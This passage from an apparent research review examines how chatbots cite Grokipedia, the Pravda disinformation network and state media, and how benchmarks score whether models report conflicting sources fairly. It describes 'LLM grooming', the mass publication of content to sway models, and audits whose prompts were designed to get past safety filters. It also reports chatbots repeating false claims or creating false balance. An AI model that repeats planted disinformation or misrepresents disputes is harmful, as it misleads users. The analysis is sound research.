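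ChatGPT mostly cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as Iran's political institutions and the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives two more examples: the Iranian government's ties to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell, and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in a libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the reporters asked about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, the HIV/AIDS epidemic or media bias against Donald Trump. Aronova's *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia* describes some of the wording from Grokipedia as harsh or poorly verified.

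OpenAI told the Guardian that GPT-5.2 searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and uses safety filters to avoid links associated with severe harms. This doesn't address the concern about accuracy, because a filter for dangerous links isn't designed to catch a wrong date or a slanted sentence.

heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that material from Grokipedia also turned up in answers from Claude, but doesn't say how often. It adds that ChatGPT allegedly used some of the material without listing Grokipedia as a source. If so, citations understate Grokipedia's influence. They can also overstate it, because many Grokipedia articles are near-copies of Wikipedia's, and an answer that cites one may contain nothing that Wikipedia lacks.

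### Larger counts of citations

The largest counts of chatbot citations come from marketing firms that sell tools to companies wanting chatbots to mention them. These firms gain if customers think citations are worth tracking. Early in 2026, one such firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18.

Law (2026) published a fuller comparison, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, in March. Law is director of content marketing at Ahrefs, which sells the database of prompts and answers used for the count.

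| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in AI answers | 356,200 | 24,914,778 |
| Pages Ahrefs had crawled | 737,930 | 3,725,102 |
| Citations per crawled page | 0.48 | 6.69 |
| Estimated monthly page views from search | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion |

Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia but about 1,600 times as much search traffic, so Law concludes that Grokipedia has a strong influence on AI answers for its size. Grokipedia's number of citations per page is less certain. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that its site map listed 5.9 million pages by August. If Grokipedia was nearly that large in March, it had about 0.06 citations per page.

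*Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?*, a later count by Limy, another vendor, found that Wikipedia made up only 0.39% of 7.6 billion citations between May 2025 and August 2026. Its share fell from 1.46% in August 2025 to 0.22% in July 2026. Limy attributes most of the fall to a single drop between March and April 2026, but its monthly figures show that the share had already halved between January and March. The data come from 977 accounts. If these belong to businesses tracking their brands, most of the questions were probably about products, and the count is weak evidence of how often chatbots cite Wikipedia on history or politics.

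Such shares can also change quickly. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from an average of 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, the firm that collected the data, suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but can't rule out a fault in its own data collection.

### Why obscure subjects may be different

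Grokipedia may do better on obscure subjects simply because a search returns fewer other pages. This explanation is unconfirmed, since the citations in an answer don't show which pages the model read but didn't cite.

Suppose a chatbot's search returns one page from Grokipedia, and the chatbot cites three of the returned pages at random. If the search returns 30 pages, the chance that the chatbot cites Grokipedia is 10%. If it returns four, the chance is 75%. The chance is higher in the second case because the search returned fewer pages, not because the model favors Grokipedia.

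A shortage of pages could also affect the answer's content. In the prompt experiments described earlier, a much-repeated claim had less influence when the prompt also contained a page that contradicted it. A search about the January 6 attack will return many independent accounts, but a search about a little-known Iranian company may return none. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian state media in chatbots, uses the established term "data void" for a search that finds few legitimate sources.

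The Guardian's results have other possible explanations. For example, OpenAI may have taken more care over prominent political topics. Grokipedia's articles are long and full of minor details, so they may also match a narrow question better than a short Wikipedia entry.

### A newer encyclopedia with older facts

For much of 2026, Grokipedia's articles were less up to date than Wikipedia's. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April. They examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. About 13,000 suggestions were still pending. The SpaceX article did not mention the company's 12 June stock market listing, although several users had suggested adding it.

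The researchers also checked whether Grok was changing articles without recording it. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no change in the body text. Grok had been the main editor until then, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that it was making over three-quarters of all suggestions by early 2026. Its suggestions had tailed off between March and mid-April.

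Grokipedia's edit log is also a poor record of earlier changes. After what appears to have been a mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, even though their content seems to have stayed in the articles. Anyone trying to find out when a Grokipedia article began to differ from Wikipedia's would have to rely on archived copies.

Grokipedia became active again at the end of September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was rechecking entries and processing users' suggestions, and IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a redesigned version the next day. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that Grokipedia now recorded the death of the actor Sam Neill and no longer called Andy Burnham the mayor of Greater Manchester. Felapton also found that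 less prominent pages still had many errors.

If an office changes hands every four years on average, then by the earlier formula about 10% of entries naming its holder would go out of date in five months. DiResta and Robertson warn that chatbots could pass on outdated facts from Grokipedia, but did not test whether any had.

Restarting the edits did not fix older mistakes. In November, Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of Adair, a journalism professor, had 32 errors by Adair's own count in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). Wikipedia's 700-word version has none. A second Grokipedia article merges Adair with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. One person's biographies can't give an error rate. But few people look up a journalism professor, so such a page might face little competition in a search.

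### The Pravda network

According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing of their own. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report archived by the AI Incident Database. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder noted. Some researchers suspect that the network is aimed mainly at chatbots, and they call publishing in bulk to influence models "LLM grooming".

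For that report, published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their responses, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the report.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding rules. They also argued that NewsGuard had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

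Their own audit put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8%, cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
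|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues see this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, because successful grooming should have led chatbots to cite Pravda for broad claims too. The pattern suggests that competition from other sources matters. But the two explanations are compatible, since a publisher trying to influence chatbots has good reason to pick subjects that nobody else covers.

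Products also differed widely, despite the low averages. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in close to a third of its 104 responses. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim. Only four responses in the audit used a Pravda link to support a false claim. A chatbot can therefore cite a bad source without endorsing its claims, and it can also repeat a false claim without showing where it came from.

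About a third of the answers with Pravda links presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Such an answer doesn't count as supporting the claim, but it may still create false balance.

It is hard to say how common this is in ordinary use, because neither NewsGuard nor the academic audit sampled the questions people ask. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread, and the academic audit used five of NewsGuard's prompts and eight new ones about known disinformation. The audit's 5% figure also rests on less evidence than its 416 responses suggest, because they came from only 13 prompts, each used 32 times, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time.

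The remaining difference between a third and 5% could come from the scoring, the prompts or the chatbots. Some developers may also have fixed the problem after NewsGuard's report. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

How often people ask such questions matters at least as much as how the chatbots answer. If one question in 10,000 concerned a claim of this kind, a failure rate of a third would affect one answer in 30,000, and a rate of 5% would affect one in 200,000. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask them. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users rarely encounter these claims, and ask developers to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

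### State media in training data

State media can reach a model through its training data as well as through search. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state-funded or state-run outlets from FineWeb and FineWeb2, the public collections of web text described earlier. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so many articles appear more than once. Removing those repeats would leave 58 million.

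The share of English state media pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The recent part of the rise came mainly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers, not from controlled outlets publishing more.

The change is much smaller as a share of all English pages. State media fell from 0.36% of these pages to 0.19%, so pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The label "controlled" also covers very different organizations, including Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, Voice of America. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

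State media supply a larger share of the pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets produced nearly 60% of the state media in each of these two languages. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the share is 7.7% but comes entirely from independent outlets, so a high share doesn't always mean government control.

The presence of these pages doesn't prove that they change a model's answers. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and others, which found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. In their own retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues found that giving a model one country's state media moved its answers about territorial disputes towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments aim at foreigners.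 On this evidence, a model that retrieved only Morland's newspapers would be more likely to place Port Sarn in Morland. The experiment doesn't show how often a deployed chatbot retrieves such a one-sided set of pages.

Some developers filter out these sources before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excludes domains restricted by Latvia's media regulator and some Russian-language text, selected by topic. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses other views on those topics, so what remains online doesn't reflect a real consensus. A hundred articles add little evidence if their authors could not safely have written anything different, just as a hundred copies of one article would.

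### Ranking, preference or lack of alternatives

A chatbot with web search can cite a page only if the search returns it and the model then chooses it. The chance of a citation is therefore

*P*(retrieved) × *P*(chosen | retrieved).

Counting citations doesn't separate how often a chatbot's search returns a source from how often the model cites that source once it is returned. If a chatbot cites Grokipedia in 10% of its answers on some subject, the search may always return Grokipedia and the model cite it one time in ten, or the search may return it one time in ten and the model always cite it. Even when the search does return Grokipedia, the model may cite it over other usable sources or because there are no others.

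Some evidence suggests that search ranking affects which sources chatbots cite. ChatGPT and Google's two AI search features began to cite Grokipedia less in late January or early February 2026, just as it lost visibility in Google's ordinary results, according to an analyst quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility*. But Google and OpenAI may have separately decided to demote mass-produced AI text. Google's rankings also can't fully explain ChatGPT's citations, because 28.3% of the 1,000 pages it cited most had no visible Google ranking, according to EMARKETER's *AI citations leave top search rankings behind as YouTube gains influence*, using Ahrefs data.

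In the Pravda audit, Copilot cited Pravda sites far more than ChatGPT did in response to the same prompts, even though Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. This suggests the cause lay in Copilot's search or instructions more than in the underlying model, but the two products may have used different model versions.

To separate the causes, a researcher would need the full list of pages the search returned, which outsiders usually can't see. Giving the same pages to several models would reveal their preferences, and adding independent pages one at a time would show how much the lack of alternatives mattered. The most obscure subjects may have no independent page to add, and then the best a chatbot could do is tell the user that it found only one source.

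## Tests of whether models report a dispute honestly

A chatbot that finds two accounts of the Ostrel Dam, one giving 4,000 villagers and the other 14,000, can fail in several ways. It may not notice that the pages disagree. It may notice but fail to locate the disagreement, and warn only that sources differ. It may give both figures without attributing them. Or it may notice, locate and attribute the disagreement correctly, but give a typing error the same weight as a government register. Most tests score only one or two of these four abilities, so a model can do well on one test and badly on another without the results contradicting each other.

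### Noticing contradictions and inventing them

Wikipedia's editors tag articles that contradict themselves or each other. Hou, Pascale and colleagues checked 261 of these tags for *WikiContradict* (2024), confirmed 130, and wrote 253 questions whose answers depend on which passage one reads. One pair of passages disagrees about whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. In 36% of the questions, the reader has to infer the contradiction. For example, one passage gives the number of *Lusitania* survivors, while the other gives only the numbers aboard and dead.

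An answer was correct only if it gave both versions, made clear that they conflict, and showed no preference. It was partially correct if it gave one version, or gave both but preferred one. Human graders scored five models on 48 of the questions. With a plain request, each model answered between 2% and 10% correctly. The models typically failed because they relied on only one of the two passages. When told to consider conflicting information, Llama-3-70B improved from 10% to 44%, but GPT-4 only from 6% to 10%.

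When the prompt asked GPT-4 to identify any contradiction in a set of contradictory passages, it found one and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases. After the researchers edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognized this only 44% of the time and made up a contradiction in the other cases. A test that used only contradictory passages could not have shown this error. If one search in ten returned contradictory pages, then at these rates only 0.088/(0.088 + 0.504), or 15%, of GPT-4's warnings would be about real contradictions.

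More recent software raises far fewer false alarms, at least on near-duplicates. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a detector that compares new passages with those already in a collection. The detector wrongly flagged 5 of 333 near-duplicate pairs that had no conflict, and 4 of 63 pairs from different documents. However, it caught only 67% of the contradictions in WikiContradict, and only 54% of those that required reasoning.

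### What the answer should do with a conflict

WikiContradict's scoring rule makes sense for two equally well-supported Wikipedia passages, but it would penalize a model for correctly saying that one figure is better supported. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) define the right behaviour separately for each kind of conflict in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They ran 458 questions through Google Search, and people with linguistic training labelled how the results differed. The last two columns of the table show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, behaved as expected.

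| Kind of difference | Questions | Expected answer | Plain prompt | Told the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answers directly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Compatible partial answers | 115 | Combines them without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describes the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false information | 67 | Follows the current or correct source | 74.2% | 80.3% |

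When opinions conflicted, the model's answers with the plain prompt usually failed because they gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one. When there was no conflict, they often failed by hedging. Ordinary measures would have missed most of these failures, since the search results supported 96% of the model's factual sentences.

The large gain from naming the kind of conflict suggests that the model can write a fair account but often doesn't recognize when one is needed. The best model in the study identified the kind correctly only 65% of the time. The gain may exaggerate this problem, because naming the kind also gives the model a strong hint about which answers the grader will score highly. The grader was also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it matched human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

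The benchmark is a poor test for false balance because only five questions involved false information. Its rule for conflicting research may even reward false balance. For example, one question in that category is whether paracetamol works better than a placebo, and a neutral summary of both sides would be wrong if the better trials agree.

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) separately scores a model's recognition of the conflict, its use of the evidence and its conclusion. An answer fails if it hedges without ranking the alternatives, which is nearly the opposite of WikiContradict's rule. "Probably 4,000, though one edition has 14,000" would pass here but be only partially correct under WikiContradict, so the two tests' percentages aren't comparable.

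Attribution gets less attention. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), an answer passes if it reports the conflict and fails if it blindly trusts one side. In the sample question, a memo schedules an event for 28 October and a website notice moves it to the 29th. The passing answer gives both dates with their sources but doesn't have to say which day to attend. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) is stricter about attribution. It fails "some sources say yes, others say no" because that answer doesn't match each position to a source.

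### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how much of an answer the supplied documents both support and contradict. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Let *D⁺* be the number of documents that support a claim and *D⁻* the number that contradict it. The score has two forms:

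- CS-C is the share of claims for which both *D⁺* and *D⁻* are above zero.
- CS-R is the average of *D⁻*/(*D⁺* + *D⁻*) over all claims.

Lower is better on both measures. Suppose the prompt contains three encyclopedia entries on the Ostrel Dam, two giving the number of villagers forced to move as 4,000 and one giving it as 14,000, and the model answers: "The Ostrel Dam was completed in 1962, brought electricity to the capital and forced 4,000 villagers to move."

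| Claim | *D⁺* | *D⁻* | *D⁻*/(*D⁺* + *D⁻*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam was completed in 1962 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| It brought electricity to the capital | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| It forced 4,000 villagers to move | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

CS-C is 1/3, or 0.33, and CS-R is 0.33/3, or 0.11. The score has correctly picked out the claim that needed a qualification.

Suppose the model instead writes that two encyclopedias give 4,000 and a third gives 14,000. If the software keeps this as one claim, every document supports part of it. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so both scores fall to zero. But if the software splits it into a claim about 4,000 and a claim about 14,000, the documents may contradict each half. CS-C is then 2/4, or 0.50, and CS-R is 0.25, so the more honest answer gets the worse score. An answer that leaves out the villagers gets zero, the best possible score.

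Copies also distort CS-R. If nine more websites repost the 4,000 figure, the ratio for that claim drops from 1/3 to 1/12, although the evidence has hardly changed. And if "relocated 4,000 villagers" counts as support for "uprooted 4,000 villagers", the score can't detect the difference in framing.

The labelling works well for factual conflicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93% of 2,293 test items from five sources. Of the 50 errors the researchers examined, 28 came from mistakes in the original data.

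The researchers then had three models write reports on 100 contentious topics from conflicting web pages. For GPT-5.4 Mini, CS-C was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with a request to hedge, and 0.502 with detailed rules on attribution. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 0.539 to 0.558. Prompting may barely help, or the models may have attributed the claims and the software then split them up. Liu and colleagues suspect the splitting may be partly responsible, and call the results suggestive.

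The score was more useful as feedback. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of questions correctly with search results, 86.8% with a prompt that encouraged it to attend to the evidence, and 89.0% after it saw which of its claims had conflicting support. In one failure, the model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer because it gave too much weight to several documents that wrongly said chewing it was illegal.

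### Balance between conflicting passages

ContextConflict, the dataset that Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, contains 5,781 samples covering six kinds of conflict. Three kinds involve false information, flawed reasoning, or claims that were true at different times. These have a right answer, so they are scored on accuracy. In the other three, the passages express different perspectives, describe something at different levels of detail, or concern different things with the same name. These call for a summary that covers every passage.

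The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to each summary. They used a small language model to measure how much more probable the summary became when they added that passage to the prompt, averaged over every combination of the other passages. They then scored how unequal the contributions were, from 0 for equal contributions to 100 for a summary that drew on only one passage. With two passages, the score is the difference between their percentage shares, so a 65–35 split scores 30.

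| Model | Reasoning (accuracy) | False information (accuracy) | Time (accuracy) | Same name (inequality) | Detail (inequality) | Perspective (inequality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
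| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

The models differ much less on perspectives than on accuracy. GPT-5 is more than twice as accurate as Llama-3.1-8B on false information, but its inequality score for perspectives is only seven points better.

A simple classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations could distinguish conflicting prompts from consistent ones for most kinds of conflict. In the middle and later layers, it gave a random conflicting prompt a higher conflict score than a random consistent one more than 85% of the time. The pattern was broadly similar in GPT-OSS-20B. These results show that the models' activations contain information about the conflict, but not that the models use it when they write.

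The bias towards early passages could be large. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage contributed 69% when the passages concerned different things with the same name, 38% when they differed in detail and 35% when they differed in perspective. Given the average number of passages, equal shares would have been about 34%, 19% and 22%.

To correct this, Yang and colleagues recorded the model's activations for each passage alone and averaged them, then compared the average with the activations for all the passages together. As the model wrote, they added the direction of the difference to its activations, without retraining the model. Llama-3.1-8B's inequality score for perspectives fell from 36.9 to 27.7, and its accuracy on time conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. GPT-OSS-20B improved less, and its score for differences in detail got slightly worse. The method requires access to a model's internals,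 so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

Equal use of passages is also a doubtful goal for rival versions, because nine copies of one account would get nine tenths of the summary and a single independent account would get one tenth. The measure would also miss a slanted verb. Suppose two near-duplicates together raise the log-probability of an answer by 60, and the one with "uprooted" contributes 5 more than the other because the answer uses the same verb. The inequality score is 5/60, or about 8 out of 100, which is better than any model's average in the table even though the answer uses one side's framing.

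### When one document is wrong

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly how models weigh contradictory documents. It groups 1,840 web documents into 920 contradictory pairs on 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Experts judged what each document claimed, and scientific evidence determined the correct answer to each question. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B, a version of that Llama model with further medical training.

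| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | Meditron3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Correct one | 97.5% | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect one | 64.5% | 60.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 79.6% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 79.8% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o lost 13 points when the incorrect document came first. The right answer is "no" in 73.5% of the instances, so a program that always answered "no" would beat Llama-3.1-8B whenever that model was given any document. Meditron3-8B's medical training appears to have helped it recognize bad evidence.

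The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that followed the instruction got the answer wrong when its only document was incorrect. The models also had to answer yes or no, so their answers don't show whether they noticed the conflict. The earlier forced-choice experiments had the same limitation.

Newer models are not clearly better at this kind of task. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), conflicting evidence lowered GPT-5.1's scores by 23% to 63% and GPT-4o's by 20% to 62%, depending on the setting.

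### The developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI's main public measures of balance and loaded language are their tests of political bias, which involve no source documents.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing sides, such as a case for Democratic healthcare policy and a case for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

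The grader was a Claude model, which could have favoured Claude. Crude favouritism looks unlikely, since two competitors scored slightly higher. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with people. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if each grader passes about 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% by chance.

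The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one answer merely described the issue as complex. Claude's reading seems better for such answers, but Llama 4's low score depends partly on how a grader interprets the instructions.

The grader may also share its idea of balance with the models it grades, as the judges of Grokipedia may have done. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which uses the same 1,350 pairs, warns that its Claude grader may favour the style of the Claude model that wrote its training examples. Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for discussing politics in a balanced way, so a high score partly confirms that Claude learned Anthropic's idea of balance. It doesn't show whether readers on both sides would find the answers balanced.

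In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 AI responses. A response counted as neutral if it received similar approval from both sides. By default, every model except Grok received more approval from liberals on average, though the lean varied by issue. This method doesn't rely on a model's idea of fairness, but approval can't replace accuracy, because both sides may approve of an answer that gives a false claim equal weight.

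OpenAI's test is closer to the problem of loaded wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
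- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

The most biased models overall were o3, which scored 0.138, and GPT-4o, which scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions increased it most. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were political, the estimate would mean that fewer than 1% of political responses show signs of bias.

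OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. The test therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that reads two slanted entries and has to describe their subject. Later work has kept the same format. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules to prompts in different languages, and a June 2026 system card from Anthropic still has a section on even-handedness.

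### A proposed test for reframed near-duplicates

None of these tests gives a model the same passage in two framings and checks how the model handles the difference. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run.

A researcher would write 50 short encyclopedia passages about invented subjects. Each passage would appear in three cases:

| Case | Encyclopedia A | Encyclopedia B | Good answer |
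|---|---|---|---|
| Different framing | "uprooted 4,000 villagers" | "relocated 4,000 villagers" | Gives the agreed facts and attributes each verb |
| One false version | "relocated 14,000 villagers" | "relocated 4,000 villagers" | Gives 4,000 and treats 14,000 as an error, if it mentions it |
| No dispute | "brought electricity to the capital" | "supplied the capital with electricity" | Answers without suggesting a disagreement |

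In the case where one version is false, the prompt would also include the resettlement register, which lists 4,000 people, because without it the model would have no good reason to prefer either figure. The question would always be neutral, such as "What happened to the villagers when the dam was built?"

Four features would vary independently. Version A could appear five times and B once, the reverse, or each once. Either could have the later date, or they could share one. Both could come from encyclopedias of equal standing, or an anonymous blog could replace either encyclopedia. Either version could come first. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, or 8,100 prompts for 50 passages in three cases. Copies of a version would stay together, and unrelated text would keep every prompt the same length, so that adding copies didn't also change the passages' positions. *Training-Free Interventions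 for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) similarly recommends moving or emphasizing a passage without otherwise changing it, and including a comparison in which the emphasized passage is wrong.

The effect of copying would be the share of answers that adopt A's version when A has five copies, minus the share that adopt A's version when B has five copies. This effect should be near zero, and so should the effects of order and date, because the event took place in 1962 and neither edition cites new research. In 12 of the 54 combinations, one version has more copies and the other has the later date. Those combinations would show directly whether extra copies influence answers more than a later date does.

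The next table gives scores for three possible answers to a prompt in which five websites carry Encyclopedia A's entry and one carries Encyclopedia B's, which frames the subject differently.

| Answer | Notices | Locates | Attributes | Weighs | Adopts a frame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dam uprooted 4,000 villagers." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| "Most sources say the dam uprooted 4,000 villagers, but one says it relocated them." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
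| "The dam forced no change in the agreed figure of 4,000 villagers who moved. Encyclopedia A and its copies call this an uprooting, and Encyclopedia B calls it a relocation." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The answer beginning "Most sources" loses the point for weighing because it counts five copies as five sources. When sources differ in framing, weighing means presenting the agreed facts as undisputed and not treating copies as independent support, since it can't mean deciding which verb is right.

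A model could do well on this case by reporting a dispute every time, so it should get credit for a passage only if it handles all three cases correctly under the same settings. A model that got each case right 80% of the time, independently, would get credit for about 51% of passages (0.8³). Reporting results for each case as well would show whether failures came from false balance or from invented disputes.

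Grading would be easier than in most of the published tests because the researcher knows which words differ. Software could find "uprooted" in an answer, leaving the grader to decide whether the answer attributes it. People should still check those decisions, because individual model judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) matched the human label on 43% to 67% of disputed cases about whether a source supported a claim. People should also confirm beforehand that each pair of passages differs in framing but not in fact. They could adapt a five-point scale from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which runs from indistinguishable texts to open advocacy.

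The answer "4,000 villagers moved" is the hardest to score. It gets no points for noticing, locating or attributing, but it uses neither encyclopedia's verb, and it may be the best answer for a reader who wanted one sentence. The test should therefore record separately whether an answer adopts a frame, and then ask the model how the encyclopedias describe the move. Invented disputes also have no partisans who could object to an answer. To learn whether partisans agree that an attribution is fair, researchers would need a smaller set of real passages graded by people from each side.

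## Methods for training models to handle disputes

Developers can change how a model treats rival versions by changing its training text, its weights, the form of its answers, the rewards it gets in training, or its activations as it writes. The experiments described here tested these methods only on contradictions, such as 4,000 villagers in one version and 14,000 in another. Any prediction about how a method would handle reframed versions, such as "relocated" in one and "uprooted" in another, is a guess based on how the method works.

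### Removing, grouping and labelling copies

A correction is usually a near-duplicate of the text it corrects, so a filter that removes near-duplicates may keep the error and delete the correction.

Suppose ten websites carry a version of the Ostrel Dam entry that gives the number of villagers as 4,000, and one carries a version that gives it as 14,000. The table shows the probability a model would give 4,000 if it matched frequencies exactly.

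| What the developer keeps | Probability of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| All eleven copies | 0.91 |
| One copy, chosen at random | 1 (ten times in eleven) or 0 (once in eleven) |
| One copy of each version | 0.50 |
| Both versions, weighted by the evidence | 0.64 |

The last row uses the earlier calculation, in which nine of the ten pages were probably copies and the page with 14,000 was independent. Random deletion will most likely remove the 14,000 figure. Keeping one copy of each version preserves it, but gives a typing error as much weight as the original entry.

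To handle disputes better, a developer would have to group texts by shared wording, separate each group into versions that differ in a number, name, date or loaded word, and estimate how many independent sources each version has. A program that compared only the facts would treat a text that says "relocated" and one that says "uprooted" as the same version and delete one of them.

Software can also group copies after a search. In the repetition experiment by Schuster and colleagues, two accounts listed above one table had much less influence than two accounts that each had a table. A prompt that prints a shared text once, under the names of all the sites that carry it, would probably remove most of the effect of copying. It should also identify any site that did its own research, because otherwise it would remove most of the effect of genuine agreement too. Schuster and colleagues note that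 deleting duplicates would have worked on their identical tables, but warn that real collections are harder to clean and that any cleaning should take the source into account.

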